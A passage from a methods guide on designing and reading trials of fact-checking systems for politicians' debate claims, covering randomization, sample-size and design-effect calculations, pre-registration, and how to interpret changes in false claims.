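| Which debates in a series have captions | Whether candidates are more accurate on nights with captions | Lasting effects, if the same candidates take part in both kinds of debate |
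| Which speakers' verdicts the operator publishes | The effect of a speaker's own verdicts | The effect of having a checker at all |

The Italian trial randomly selected politicians for fact-checking. Mattozzi and colleagues point out that it couldn't measure the effect of having fact-checkers compared with having none, because every politician already faced some risk of being checked.

Comparing the unflagged members of a checked council with all the members of an unchecked one would overstate the system's effect on speakers who are never flagged. This comparison removes the least accurate speakers from only one side, so the checked council would look more truthful even if the system had not changed what anyone said.

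A second random draw, this time within each checked council, would solve the problem. For the first month, the software would judge every member but publish verdicts on only a randomly chosen half, without saying which half. Comparing the unpublished half with members of councils still waiting for checks would show whether people become more careful because checks are happening around them. Comparing the two halves with each other would show what publishing a member's own verdicts adds. The drawback is that the public would miss some correct verdicts for a month.

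Politicians may also talk to each other about the checker. Nyhan and Reifler sent their letters while all nine legislatures were out of session, partly to give legislators who got a warning fewer chances to discuss it with those who didn't. Assigning whole councils by lot reduces this problem, as long as few politicians sit on more than one.

The evaluator must keep counting people in their original group. If careless candidates stop attending debates once the captions appear, the average accuracy of the speakers on stage will rise even though no individual has become more accurate.

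If an operator can't assign fact-checks at random, an evaluator could compare the claims that editors flagged with similar ones that they almost flagged. Cage, Gallo and colleagues similarly worked with the news agency AFP for *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, recording the stories that its fact-checkers proposed at daily meetings so that they could compare the ones AFP checked with similar ones it didn't. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one, because the editors' reasons for not flagging a claim might also affect what the politician says next. More data wouldn't remove this doubt. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* draws on almost 12 million posts, and it still recommends field experiments because unmeasured changes could have affected its results.

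### How many politicians a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to repeat the 2012 letter experiment, in which 2.8% of legislators without a warning drew criticism, compared with 1.3% of those with one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two percentages written as decimals, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The result is 7.85 × (0.0272 + 0.0128) / 0.015², or about 1,400 politicians per group. Nyhan and Reifler sent warnings to 392 politicians and had 777 in the comparison group, which gave them only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found.

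The experiment needed so many people because public criticism was rare. A legislator who made five false claims that nobody noticed counted the same as one who made none. Counting every claim provides far more information. At Verum Signal's rate, each candidate in a two-person debate makes about 24 checkable claims, so nine speakers would make more than 200.

Those claims aren't independent, however. A careless speaker makes many of the false ones, and a candidate who repeats one false line five times has made one decision, not five. The number of claims must therefore rise by a factor called the design effect:

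**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r**

In this formula, *m* is the number of claims per speaker, and *r* measures how similar each speaker's claims are in accuracy. *r* is 0 if knowing who is speaking doesn't help predict whether a claim is true, and 1 if each speaker is always right or always wrong. The table uses an assumed *r* of 0.1, at which speakers' long-run shares of false claims would typically differ from the average by about 13 percentage points. With 24 claims per speaker, the design effect is then 3.3.

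| Fall in the share of claims that are false | Claims per group, if independent | Speakers per group, if independent | Speakers per group, if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 196 | 9 | 27 |
| From 20% to 15% | 903 | 38 | 125 |
| From 20% to 18% | 6,036 | 252 | 830 |

The fall in the first row is proportionally about as large as the one in the letter experiment, but detecting it takes 27 speakers per group instead of 1,400.

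Recording four debates per speaker instead of one would quadruple the coding but only reduce the number of speakers needed from 125 (second row) to about 99. Recording one debate per speaker before the checker starts would reduce it to about 72, if the differences between speakers are stable, because the evaluator could then compare how much each speaker changed.

Debates also provide an unusually large number of checkable statements. Before the Italian trial began, the 45 MPs who were never checked during it each made an average of 0.42 such statements a week. At that rate, it would take more than a year to collect as many from one MP as a debate provides in an evening.

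Randomizing whole councils requires still more speakers, because members of one council argue about the same issues and copy each other's lines. If the correlation between members of the same council is 0.05 and each council has 40 members, the number of speakers needed in each group rises from 125 to about 370, or ten councils. With only four councils, two of them checked, there are just six ways to choose which two are checked, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in six. A simple trial with half the councils checked needs at least eight councils to reach the 5% level in a two-sided test.

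### Publishing the plan first

Before the first start date, the evaluator should publish the main outcome, the length of the trial, the smallest improvement worth paying for, and whether "half true" counts as false. Making these choices after seeing the results makes it easy to find an apparent success. If a system has no effect and the evaluator tests five unrelated outcomes, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant.

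Mattozzi and colleagues registered the Italian trial with the American Economic Association. Their entry lists the number of statements, how many were checkable and how truthful those were, but leaves blank the smallest effect the trial could detect. The entry is dated January 2022, six months after the trial ended. They say in their article that they submitted their plan before the trial began, and a public entry from that time would have let readers confirm this.

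### Reading the results

The same fall in false claims can have very different causes.

| Result | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| False claims fall, and the number of checkable claims stays the same | Speakers replaced false claims with accurate ones | Whether more of the accurate claims are misleading |
| False and checkable claims fall by the same number | Speakers dropped false claims without adding accurate ones, as in Italy | Whether they said less or became vaguer |
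| False claims fall, and correct claims fall too | Speakers are avoiding facts | Whether voters know less than before |
| False claims fall, and misleading but true claims rise | Speakers found wording that passes | What voters conclude from the new wording |
| The number of false claims stays the same, but their share falls | Speakers added safe facts | Whether the added facts tell voters anything new |
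| False claims rise, but their share stays the same | Speakers are talking more, as the most misleading accounts on X did | Whether they also talked more in places without the checker |
| False claims fall in debates and rise at rallies | Speakers moved the claims | The total across all places, and how many people heard them |
| The checker's flags fall, but the coders' count doesn't | Speakers learned to get past the checker, or the software changed | How the current version judges old recordings |
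| False claims fall only among speakers whose verdicts are public | Speakers respond to their own verdicts, not to the general threat | Whether the effect lasts as verdicts accumulate |

The evaluator should report both shares and counts. A speaker who makes no checkable claims has no share of false ones, so an analysis of shares alone would leave out the people who had become completely vague.

A trial can find "no significant change" because it was too small to detect the checker's effect or because the checker has little effect. Suppose the best estimate is that false claims fell by two percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of eight to a rise of four. The checker might still be working well. If the range runs only from a fall of one point to a rise of one, the operator can conclude that the checker doesn't noticeably deter false claims, and should decide whether to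 keep it based on what viewers learn from it.
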